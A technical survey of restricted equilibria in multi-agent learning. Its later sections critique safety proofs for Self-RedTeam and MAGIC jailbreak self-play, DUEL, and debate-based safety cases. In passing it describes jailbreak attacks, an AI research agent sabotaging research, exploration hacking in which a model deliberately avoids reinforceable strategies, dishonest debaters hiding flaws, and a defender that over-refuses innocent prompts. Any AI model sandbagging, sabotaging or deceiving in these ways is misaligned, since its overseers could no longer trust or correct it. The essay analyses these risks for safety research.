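The definition covers only states that occur. In Zinkevich's game without noise or restrictions, suppose the column player always plays R, the row player always plays D, and play continues forever. The left state then never occurs. Changing a single action gains the column player nothing, so this joint policy qualifies, even though the column player could win every round by playing L in both the start state and the left state. Starting some episodes in the left state would rule out this joint policy. The actor-critic method guarantees more than the definition requires, because the agents' average regret in a state tends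 to zero even if play reaches that state more and more rarely.

An agent might also gain by changing its whole policy, even when no single action helps on average. This gain is small when each agent has little influence on the state. For example, consider a fishery shared by 100 boats. If all of them go from no fishing to full fishing, the probability that a healthy stock declines rises by 0.5, and the probability that a depleted stock recovers falls by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the average behaviour from either algorithm is eventually a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of 0.09 per step. For policy gradient, this result requires that episodes can start with the stock in either condition. The error is inversely proportional to the number of boats. The same kind of bound applies to drivers choosing routes through a large network.

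All these theorems are for tabular policies. In the proofs, each agent runs a separate no-regret algorithm, or an equivalent gradient update, in each state. An agent that uses one set of weights for all states cannot do that, because lowering its regret in one state may raise it in another.

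## Whether missing equilibria matter in large problems

Bowling and Veloso meant their counterexamples partly as a warning about scale. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents can learn in large problems only if their designers restrict the policies they can play.
2. The restrictions that make learning tractable usually violate the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium.
3. Most multi-agent learning algorithms either compute equilibria or can converge only to one.
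4. So the techniques that let agents cope with large problems also undermine the algorithms.

Poker supports the first premise. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{18}$ game states, while the best equilibrium solvers of the time could handle about $10^{12}$ (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, 2009), so poker programs had to solve a simplified game. Today's agents more often use neural networks, which also restrict them.

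The second premise is only partly true. Conditions such as statewise convexity guarantee an equilibrium, but a game may have one without them. Some useful restrictions also satisfy these conditions, such as limiting agents' memory when they can see the full state.

The third premise holds for most algorithms, though not for no-regret learning. But learners rarely reach an exact equilibrium even when one exists, so its absence may make almost no difference. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each draw their moves using a 32-bit random number, so every probability is a multiple of $2^{-32}$. They cannot play the game's only Nash equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third. Since both players can still play any single move with certainty, a restricted equilibrium would have to be a Nash equilibrium, so none exists. But if both players use the nearest probabilities they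 can, neither can gain more than about $2^{-32}$ (0.0000000002) a round by switching.

What matters in a large problem is therefore how much agents can still gain by switching at the best joint policy they can play.

### Playable policies close to an equilibrium

The main reply to the warning is that a flexible enough policy class contains something close to a Nash equilibrium, and that this is good enough. Let $\pi^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of the unrestricted game and $\bar\pi$ a joint policy that the limited agents can play. Suppose that for every agent $i$:

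- whatever policy agent $i$ uses, its value changes by at most $\eta$ when the others switch from $\pi^*_{-i}$ to $\bar\pi_{-i}$;
- its value changes by at most $\eta$ when everyone, including agent $i$, switches from $\pi^*$ to $\bar\pi$.

Then for any policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{\langle \pi_i',\,\bar\pi_{-i}\rangle} \;\le\; V_i^{\langle \pi_i',\,\pi^*_{-i}\rangle} + \eta \;\le\; V_i^{\pi^*} + \eta \;\le\; V_i^{\bar\pi} + 2\eta.$$

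The outer steps use the two conditions, and the middle step holds because $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium. No agent can gain more than $2\eta$ by switching, even to a policy it cannot play, so $\bar\pi$ is a restricted $2\eta$-equilibrium. The proof does not need convexity and works for any number of agents and any rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game, the result also implies that the lowest exploitability training can reach is at most $4\eta$.

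How small $\eta$ is depends on how long the agents' choices matter. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state each of $n$ agents chooses as it would under $\pi^*$ except with probability $d$. The two joint policies then lead to different actions at any given step with probability at most $nd$, and to different histories by step $t$ with probability at most $(t+1)nd$. Adding up the discounted differences gives

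$$\eta \le \frac{nd}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two agents with $d = 0.001$, the worst-case error bound is 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10. At 0.99, the bound is 20 out of a possible 100. So even if a network closely matches an equilibrium in every state, the bound allows a large error in a long game.

The reply fails when the policy class contains nothing close to the unrestricted equilibrium policy. In Zinkevich's game, the row player's equilibrium policy differs between the left and right states, so a player that must act identically in both will depart from that policy with probability at least one half in at least one state. Whatever policies the restricted players use, one of them can gain at least about 0.21 per round by switching. A larger network does not help if its input lacks the information needed to tell the states apart.

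The reply shows that a good joint policy exists among the playable ones, but training may settle on a different one or keep changing policies.

### One bell curve or several

Games with continuous actions are a clear test of whether missing equilibria matter, because the standard policy network outputs a single bell curve and many equilibria need more than one. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) compares these policies with mixtures, in which the network outputs several bell curves and a probability for each.

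In the two-point game, players 1 and 2 choose numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ between −2 and 2. A player gets a bonus of 1 from the other for choosing −1 or 1, and the bonus falls off steeply with distance from those numbers. Player 1 also wins $(a_1 - 0.4)(a_2 - 0.4)$ from player 2. In equilibrium, both choose −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Each player's choices average 0.4, so the other cannot profit from the product term, and both always collect the bonus.

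A single bell curve centred on 0.4 misses most of the bonus, and a narrow one centred on −1 or 1 does not average 0.4. Player 1 does best on the same side of 0.4 as player 2, but player 2 does best on the opposite side from player 1, so one of them can always gain by switching and no pair of single bell curves is an equilibrium. Player 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of only about −0.83, and player 2 cannot hold player 1's payoff below about 0.36. The players' combined gain from switching is therefore never below about 1.2, however long they train.

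With three bell curves, the mixture method reliably came close to the equilibrium. With two, which should be enough, success depended on where they started. If both start above 1, gradient steps are unlikely to move one of them down to −1.

By contrast, a single bell curve works well when the equilibrium is a single number for each player. Kubíček and colleagues prove this for games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own choice and both players use curves with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Their method penalises each player for moving away from a reference curve, then replaces the reference with the solution and repeats. It converges to policies with exploitability at most

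$$\frac{M_1 + M_2}{2}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ bound the curvature of the payoff in each player's choice. If both are 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.01. Here the playable class contains something close to an equilibrium, as the general argument requires.

They also tested four games with several moves. The single-Gaussian learner was PPO, and the mixtures had four bell curves.

| Game | What players choose | One Gaussian with PPO | Mixture of four |
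|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (3 cards) | Bets from 0.25 to 2 | Fell well short of equilibrium | Came close |
| Leduc poker (6 cards) | Bets and raises from 0.25 to 2 | Came close | Came close |
| Sequential Blotto, 3 turns | Resources to commit each turn | Fell well short | Came close |
| Sequential Blotto, 5 turns | Resources to commit each turn | Fell well short | Came close |

The mixture method also uses the penalty and PPO does not, so some of PPO's shortfall may come from cycling rather than from the shape of its policies. The two-point game gives clearer evidence because the limit there follows from the payoffs.

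In one test game, the equilibrium spreads over a whole interval, so no finite mixture of Gaussians can reproduce it exactly. PSRO, which adds one Gaussian policy to its population in every iteration, came closer to equilibrium than the mixtures did in that game. With long training, it also came closer in the games with several moves, but the mixtures reached strong play much sooner.

The method also scales to large games. After four days of self-play on one GPU, a network that used five bell curves to choose bet sizes played 900,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition. The network won an average of 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about equally strong.

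### Agents with finite memory

In *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, Zhu and Lin (2025) prove that if agents can see the current state, a discounted game has a Nash equilibrium for any memory length $K$ in which every agent uses only that state and the last $K$ steps. Treating the recent history as part of the state gives a larger stochastic game with finitely many states. The agents' policies are stationary in that game, so each agent can choose its action probabilities freely for each recent history.

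Zhu and Lin also show that an agent gains nothing from remembering more than $K$ steps if all the others use $K$ or fewer. No agent can therefore gain by deviating from these equilibria, even with unlimited memory. Longer memory can add better equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better in any single round by defecting. Without memory, the only equilibrium is for both always to defect. With one step of memory, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move.

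The result does not extend to opponents that randomly pick one of several strategies before play and then follow it. The best response may need unlimited memory, because evidence of which strategy the opponent picked can come from arbitrarily early in play. Zhu and Lin show that the best response is also hard to compute.

If agents cannot see the state, even an agent acting alone may need its entire history. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, give conditions under which a short window is nearly as good. In their truncated game, each agent uses only the last $\ell$ items of public information and the last $\ell$ items of its own private information. This game has finitely many states and actions, so Fink's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. They prove that it is an approximate equilibrium of the original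 game if old information loses its influence in three ways:

- Beliefs based on the last $\ell$ public items differ by at most $f(\ell)$ from beliefs based on all of them.
- Dropping older private information changes the probabilities of the next public item by at most $g(\ell)$.
- Each agent's beliefs about the state and about the others' recent private information change by at most $h(\ell)$ when it drops its own older information.

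If all three amounts shrink to zero as the window grows, so does the possible gain from deviating, which is at most

$$\varepsilon(\ell) = \frac{2\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(4f(\ell) + 4\gamma\, g(\ell) + h(\ell)\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest reward in absolute value. In one class of examples, $f$ and $h$ equal $\alpha^{\ell}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, and $g$ is zero. With $\bar r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is $1000 \times 0.5^{\ell}$. It is about 1 for a window of 10 steps and about 0.001 for 20. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it takes 88 steps to bring the bound below 0.1.

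In these examples, $\alpha$ is the product of two numbers. One measures how strongly the current hidden state affects the next one, and the other is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same signal in two different states. If the hidden state never changes, like a card dealt at the start of a hand, $\alpha$ is at least 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Sang and Maheshwari also assume that beliefs based on public information do not depend on the agents' strategies. Poker violates this assumption because what a bet reveals about a player's cards depends on that player's betting strategy.

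Even when the theorem applies, the truncated game can be enormous. With four possible public items per step, a 20-step window can hold about a trillion different sequences. An agent would need a network to handle them, which again raises the question of which policies the network can represent.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a similar result for a learning algorithm. It applies to games of fixed length in which each agent's actions affect only its own state and observations, and the rewards at each step have a potential. The forgetting condition is that updating two different beliefs about the state with the same action and observation shrinks the gap between them by at least a fixed fraction $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.2, at most about 1% of the gap remains after 20 steps. Under these conditions, agents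 learn an approximate equilibrium without communicating or observing one another, and the resources they need do not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Finer abstractions that do worse

Loosening a restriction can make the resulting strategy more exploitable. Waugh and colleagues showed that this can happen when an abstraction, or simplified game, is made finer. In practice, though, poker researchers spent years solving larger and larger abstractions, and the largest generally won the annual competitions.

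They used limit Leduc hold'em, which has a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a public card is dealt after a round of betting. The game is small enough to compute a strategy's exploitability exactly, meaning how much a perfect opponent could win against it. They limited what each player could distinguish, solved the resulting game, and measured the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, in thousandths of a bet per hand. Players without a full view know only whether the public card pairs their own.

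| First player's view | Opponent's view when solving | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its private card is a king | Whether its private card is a king | 272.2 |
| Its exact private card | Its exact private card | 359.9 |
| Everything | Its exact private card | 491.0 |
| Whether its private card is a king | Everything | 69.0 |
| Its exact private card | Everything | 55.2 |
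| Everything | Everything | 0 |

Letting both players tell jacks from queens raised exploitability by about a third. In a no-limit version, allowing another bet size also raised exploitability, from 238.0 when players could bet only all their chips to 373.3 when they could also bet the size of the pot.

Each of these simplified games has an equilibrium, since the players forget nothing and can randomise freely. The problem is that the first player's strategy is a good answer to an opponent who cannot exploit its mistakes. Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix game in which the row player wins these amounts from the column player:

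| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees it a payoff of about 5.3. If the column player has only a and b, any probability of B from 5/8 upwards is an equilibrium strategy, and all of these guarantee at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c without d moves the equilibrium probability to 6/11, because c makes B look worse and the row player can't yet see that A is worse still. This strategy guarantees only about 3.3 in the full game, where the column player can choose d.

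Refinement is safe if the opponent has no restrictions while the game is being solved. In a zero-sum game, the player's equilibrium strategy then has the best worst case of any strategy it can play, so giving it more strategies cannot make that worst case worse. This matches the table, where exploitability falls from 69.0 to 55.2 to 0 when the opponent sees everything. But Waugh and colleagues point out that solving a large poker game with even one unrestricted player is usually infeasible.

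The choice of equilibrium matters too. In one abstraction, the solver found a strategy with exploitability 345.7, although another equilibrium of the same abstraction had only 232.9. But even when Waugh and colleagues compared only the least exploitable equilibria, refining an abstraction could still increase exploitability.

*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves the guarantee again for a general class of poker-like games, but *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) notes that it fails once both players use abstractions. *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* (Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2009) found that abstractions that make players forget information leave some algorithms ill-defined and remove the guarantees of others, but can still improve play in very large games. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall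 Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) describes combinations of card and betting abstractions as central to several algorithms for no-limit hold'em, and also describes newer methods that limit the loss an abstraction can cause.

Recent methods often learn the abstraction and then test the result in the full game. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) groups similar hands, solves the smaller game, and measures the resulting strategy against an exact best response that distinguishes all the hands. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) reports that a learned abstraction with enough capacity mirrored the structure of a small version of Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids.

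More choices can still hurt for other reasons. When Kubíček and colleagues divided a continuous action range into bins, six bins worked best in one game, and adding more made the result worse. They attribute this to a training bonus for randomness that makes the agent choose poor bins too often. Their learned bell curves suffered less because they could move to better actions.

### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

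These comparisons depend on computing exploitability exactly, which requires a full search for the best response. Researchers can now do this in larger games than before. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc hold'em. For larger games, it compares agents by playing them against each other.

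The usual alternative to calculating exploitability exactly is to train a new network against the frozen policies. Apart from sampling error, this gives only a lower bound, because training may not find the best policy an agent could switch to. A high estimate therefore shows that the frozen policies are exploitable, but a low one may mean only that training found a weak response.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained ten PPO attackers against each side for 3,000 gradient steps in a 13-card version of Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. They played 100,000 games with each attacker and added the best results for the two sides. In Goofspiel, their method's estimate at the end of training was 0.168, compared with 0.356 for the same learning algorithm without their learned model of the game. They warn that such estimates are comparable only between methods tested with the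 same attack budget. Even then, the ranking could be wrong if one method's policies are harder for PPO to attack without being closer to equilibrium.

Some estimates of exploitability are clearly too low. Kubíček and colleagues obtained negative values for some Blotto strategies, but true exploitability cannot be negative because an agent can always keep its current policy. Training probably failed to find a best response. The attackers used a single bell curve, but this does not explain the negative values, because some best response to a fixed opponent is always deterministic and a very narrow curve can approximate it. Each attack took up to 12 hours, while training the strategy itself took less than 4.

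The hold'em agent faced a poker-specific attack that takes less computation. The attack considers one decision at a time and assumes that both players only check afterwards. The attacker lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand, which is almost no evidence of how much a stronger attacker could win.

Matches between agents measure something different from exploitability. In 13-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý saw no difference in win rates between their agents and the baselines, despite the gap in estimated exploitability. In Kubíček and colleagues' early hold'em runs, newer versions kept beating older ones but did much worse against Slumbot. The agents had stopped exploring some bets during training, and their play after those bets had deteriorated. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward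 brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws.

### What a practitioner can check

A practitioner can test the policy class separately from the learning algorithm by building a version of the problem small enough to solve, training the network to imitate a known equilibrium, and computing the exact exploitability of the result. If exploitability is high even though the imitation has converged, the network probably cannot represent the equilibrium closely enough. If it is low but self-play ends up far from equilibrium, the problem is in the learning algorithm. A small version can miss difficulties that appear only at full size, so low exploitability there is weaker evidence than high exploitability.

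In the full problem, it helps to loosen one restriction at a time, for example by doubling the memory, adding bell curves or giving the network an input that separates two similar states. The attacker and its budget should stay the same, and the attacker should be able to use information that the agents lack. A large drop in exploitability suggests the restriction mattered. Exploitability may rise even if the restriction was harmful, since the agents may be exploiting each other's remaining limits. In a zero-sum game, training against a less restricted opponent can help tell whether the restriction was harmless or other limits are hiding its effect.

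The practitioner should also test the attack on a weak policy in the small game, where it should recover most of the known exploitability. In the full game, one attacker should start from the current policy, so that a clearly negative estimate indicates a fault in training. The practitioner should increase the attack budget until the estimate stops rising, and report the budget with the result.

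## Safety arguments that assume training reaches an equilibrium

Several recent methods train language models against each other and come with proofs that the models are safe or honest at an equilibrium of their game. Because the players are neural networks, training can at best reach a restricted equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium among the policies the networks can play. A restricted equilibrium may not exist, and even if one does, the proof applies only if the networks can play the policies it uses.

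### An attacker and a defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which an attacker writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer and a defender responds. In the game that the paper's theorem describes, the defender scores −1 for a harmful response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker gets the negative of the defender's score. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0.

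The theorem says that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at an equilibrium the defender gives a harmful response to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender earns −1 at the equilibrium.
3. Against the same attacker, a defender that refused everything would earn at least 0.
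4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this is not an equilibrium.

The proof uses only two alternative policies: an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything. It does not require convexity or an unrestricted choice of policies, so it also applies to any restricted equilibrium of this game in which both alternatives are available.

A network can easily end up refusing almost everything. Liu and colleagues report that another safety method cut a Llama model's compliance with innocent prompts that sound unsafe from 92% to 0.4%.

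The condition on the attacker is harder to meet. In training, the attacker has to rewrite the request it is given, and it earns a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and innocent ones innocent. Half of the requests are innocent. If the attacker can send a particular prompt at most half the time, the defender could always respond harmfully to that prompt and make up for it with perfect scores on the rest.

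The theorem also does not guarantee a useful model, because always refusing is an equilibrium strategy if refusal is the best response to at least one harmful prompt.

### Two prompts the defender cannot tell apart

To discourage the defender from refusing every prompt, the training reward has two parts. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. Suppose both amounts are 1, and the attacker can choose between two prompts, one harmful and one innocent, that the defender's network cannot tell apart.

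| Defender's response | Theorem's reward, harmful prompt | Theorem's reward, innocent prompt | Training reward, harmful prompt | Training reward, innocent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

With the theorem's reward, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to refuse both prompts, which is safe. With the training reward, the attacker prefers the innocent prompt if the defender always refuses and the harmful prompt if the defender always answers. There is therefore no equilibrium in which the defender is deterministic.

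If the defender can randomise, it refuses two thirds of the time at the equilibrium and earns an average reward of 2/3 from either prompt. This average is positive even though the defender answers the harmful prompt one time in three. With equal amounts, a harmful response to an innocent prompt also scores 0, so a reward of 0 no longer guarantees that even a single response is safe.

Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that their extra training terms act as constraints on the two players, and that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game. But step 3 of the proof needs a defender that refuses everything, and one of the constraints forbids refusing innocent prompts. With the two prompts above, a defender that never refuses the innocent one must also answer the harmful one. The constrained game then has an equilibrium in which the attacker always sends the harmful prompt and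 the defender always answers it.

The proof could be repaired by assuming that some playable defender averages at least 0 against the equilibrium attacker without refusing innocent prompts. This is a much stronger assumption than that the defender can refuse everything, because it requires the network to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

### One network in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses the same network as attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The safety proof relies on changing one role while the other stays fixed, which is not possible when the two roles share weights.

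Training adds the two roles' gradients, so it can stop where they cancel. The defender might gain from raising a weight while the attacker would gain equally from lowering it. Neither role is then playing even a locally best response, so the theorem does not apply. For a fairer test of equilibrium, researchers could copy the finished network, freeze one copy as the defender, and train the other as the attacker to see whether it improves, then swap the roles.

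### A version that needs no equilibrium

Part of the guarantee holds even if the game has no equilibrium. If the defender's weights are bounded, some playable defender has the best worst-case reward. Refusing everything always earns at least 0 under the theorem's reward, so if that policy is playable, the defender with the best worst-case reward also averages at least 0 against every attacker.

In this version the defender commits first, which matches deployment, where attackers can study a finished model. Liu and colleagues instead write the objective as $\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}$, so the attacker commits first. The order matters when policies are restricted, and a defender that responds optimally to one attacker may do badly against another.

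### What Self-RedTeam achieved

The measured gains do not depend on the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest, a Qwen2.5 model, the share of disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful response on the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender on a fixed set of prompts reduced it to 51%. Compliance with innocent prompts made to look harmful fell from 99% to 97%. Training against an attacker that keeps changing therefore seems to help, whether or not the attacker and defender are near an equilibrium.

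The trained models did not reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes, where no prompt succeeds. Two automated single-prompt attacks still succeeded about 11% of the time against the largest model, and 19% and 34% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model that judged these attacks was not the one used in training, which could account for some of the successes. Liu and colleagues say that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice and that the theorem does not guarantee convergence. They also report that the defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100% in training, but this was against the current attacker, which may not be the strongest possible.

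### A best response to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks for the attacker and the defender because their opposing objectives pull shared weights in different directions. It also replaces Nash equilibrium with subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The difference between a Nash equilibrium and a subgame perfect one matters when responses are random. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful prompt and the defender always refuses it. Suppose also that the defender would answer some innocent prompt perfectly 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time. The defender's average reward on the innocent prompt would be 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to send it, and the defender loses no reward for a bad policy on a prompt it never receives. This is a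 Nash equilibrium under the reward used in Self-RedTeam's theorem, but it is not subgame perfect.

*MAGIC* proves that at a subgame perfect equilibrium, every response the defender gives with positive probability is safe. The theorem assumes that for every prompt the defender has some fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. An optimal defender gives only responses with the highest available reward, and the fallback ensures that this reward is at least 0. The proof does not use the attacker, whose role is to find prompts on which the defender can train.

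The stronger conclusion needs a stronger premise, and restricted networks can violate it in two ways:

- **Linked responses.** If the defender cannot tell the harmful and innocent prompts apart, refusing is best for one and answering is best for the other, so no playable policy is optimal for both. There is no restricted subgame perfect equilibrium, even though the theorem's reward in Self-RedTeam gives a restricted Nash equilibrium.
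- **Random sampling.** A network with a softmax output gives every sequence of words some probability, including harmful ones. The conclusion therefore cannot hold exactly if the network samples its responses in the usual way, though it could if the network always chose the most likely word.

Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They instead alternate between updating the defender against a frozen attacker and updating the attacker against a frozen defender. This procedure can cycle, as best responses do in rock-paper-scissors.

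The MAGIC paper tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another on 320 harmful requests, and concluded that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. But all of these attackers came from the same training run. Five outside attack methods still succeeded 11% to 55% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MAGIC, compared with 44% to 75% before training. The defender became much safer, but it was still far from responding optimally to every prompt.

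On WildJailbreak, the same model's rate of harmful responses fell from 70% to 20%, compared with 44% for Self-RedTeam. The judge was the model that supplied MAGIC's training reward, which may favour MAGIC. A version with a frozen attacker had a lower rate, 13%, but it complied with only 81% of innocent prompts that sound unsafe, compared with 95% for the full method. In this comparison, the main benefit of letting the attacker learn was that the defender refused fewer innocent prompts.

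### A distribution over networks and a single pair

*DUEL* uses Glicksberg's theorem to argue that training is stable. Its Challenger writes a true claim about an image and a nearly identical false one, and its Solver judges whether each is true. The theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, which here consists of one probability distribution over whole Challenger networks and another over whole Solver networks.

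The training algorithm returns one network of each kind. The max-min equality that *DUEL* states for single networks does not follow from the theorem. Even if the equality held, it would not show that training finds the right pair.

*DUEL* next states that, when a single pair of networks is at equilibrium, the Solver must be equally accurate on true and false claims if the Challenger can adjust the difficulty of each kind separately. Such an equilibrium may not exist. The proof is that the Challenger could otherwise gain by making the easier kind harder. But at equilibrium the Challenger is already playing a best response, so it may have no way to make those claims harder.

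An implementation that matched the theorem would keep several Solver networks and draw one at random for each image, as PSRO does with its populations. The reported gains don't depend on matching the theorem. Training without human labels raised a Qwen model's average score on eight visual reasoning benchmarks from 64.6 to 66.0.

### Debate as a safety argument

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judges the debate. The hope is that the human can judge a narrow final point even when the whole question is too hard. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might use this to argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage the developer's research. The argument makes four main claims:

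1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable damage with so few errors.

"Global" means that neither debater can gain much from any change of policy, however large. Buhl and colleagues specify that the equilibrium is over the models' weights or policies, not over their moves in a single debate. It is therefore a restricted equilibrium, and Nash's theorem does not guarantee its existence. In a game with no equilibrium, the second claim would be vacuously true. Buhl and colleagues include existence among the three things a developer must show to support the first claim.

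| What a developer must show | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose | How limited policies could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Some pair of models with realistic computing power is at an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof | There may be no such pair |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Further training brings little gain, and the outputs look reasonable | Learning also stops in the corners of Zinkevich's game, where one player could gain a lot from a large change |
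| The local equilibrium is approximately global | Fast algorithms for small games, plus evidence that the models have not missed high-reward strategies | Small updates may never reveal that a large change would help |

For the third point, they think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. They call this judgement mostly a hunch and say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. But a learner can also miss a much better policy unintentionally.

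Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. It also applies only where a few errors can do little harm.

### Why one debater leads

The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed this protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw that neither side can find.

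For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime, but no fast method is known for finding its factors. A dishonest debater might argue that the number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can say which.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator does not have to find the flaw:

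1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks this subclaim down in turn, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover earns a reward if these are inconsistent with the earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
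5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example, the estimator can give each range a modest chance of containing a factor. The prover cannot gain an advantage because it cannot identify which probabilities are wrong.

The guarantee requires arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least three of its five subclaims are true, and all five are. At least three answers must be wrong to overturn it, so it changes with probability at most $5\epsilon/3$. If it required all five, the probability could be as high as $5\epsilon$.

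With $d$ levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator, however powerful.
- **Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most $P/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $P$ is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and $\eta$ is a small error.

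An honest prover can therefore earn more than one that is often wrong. The estimator in the soundness result repeatedly calls the prover's own strategy, so it can be built only once that strategy is fixed. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here the prover, commits to a policy and a follower then plays a best response to it. The leader chooses the policy that does best given this response.

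A Stackelberg equilibrium can exist where a Nash equilibrium does not. In a zero-sum game, it consists of the leader's best worst-case policy and a best response by the follower, and both exist however the policy spaces are restricted. In Zinkevich's game, the row player earns 1/2 if it leads and 3/4 if the column player leads, and neither outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Ordinary simultaneous learning need not stay at a Stackelberg equilibrium, so a training method has to let the follower adapt almost fully before each small update to the leader.

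Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers more than $1 - 5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, if its arguments are stable and it can answer the subclaims on nearly all questions. For $\rho = 2$ and $d = 3$, an honest prover can earn at least about 1/16. With these values, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires the players to be within about 0.0006 of optimal play, in a game where a single round can be worth up to 1.

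### What limits on the estimator change

This equilibrium still exists when policies are restricted, but the restrictions can make the prover's answers worse. The soundness result requires an estimator with enough computing power. If each claim has five subclaims, the bound on its size in the example above is several trillion times the length of the question, before constant factors. This is an upper limit, and a much smaller estimator may be enough in practice. But if the estimator's network cannot respond well enough, the prover may do best by giving wrong answers.

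The proof also does not show how to train the estimator. It constructs one by gradient descent using the correct answers, which would take an impractical amount of computation to obtain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded. In the example, a prover that earns 0.06 against the best possible estimator must answer at least 95% of the questions correctly, whether or not the prover is at an equilibrium. But a prover can also earn 0.06 because the estimator is weak. If the best estimator would reduce the prover's reward to 0.03, the theorem guarantees only 47% correct answers. The same problem arises when exploitability is measured with a trained opponent.

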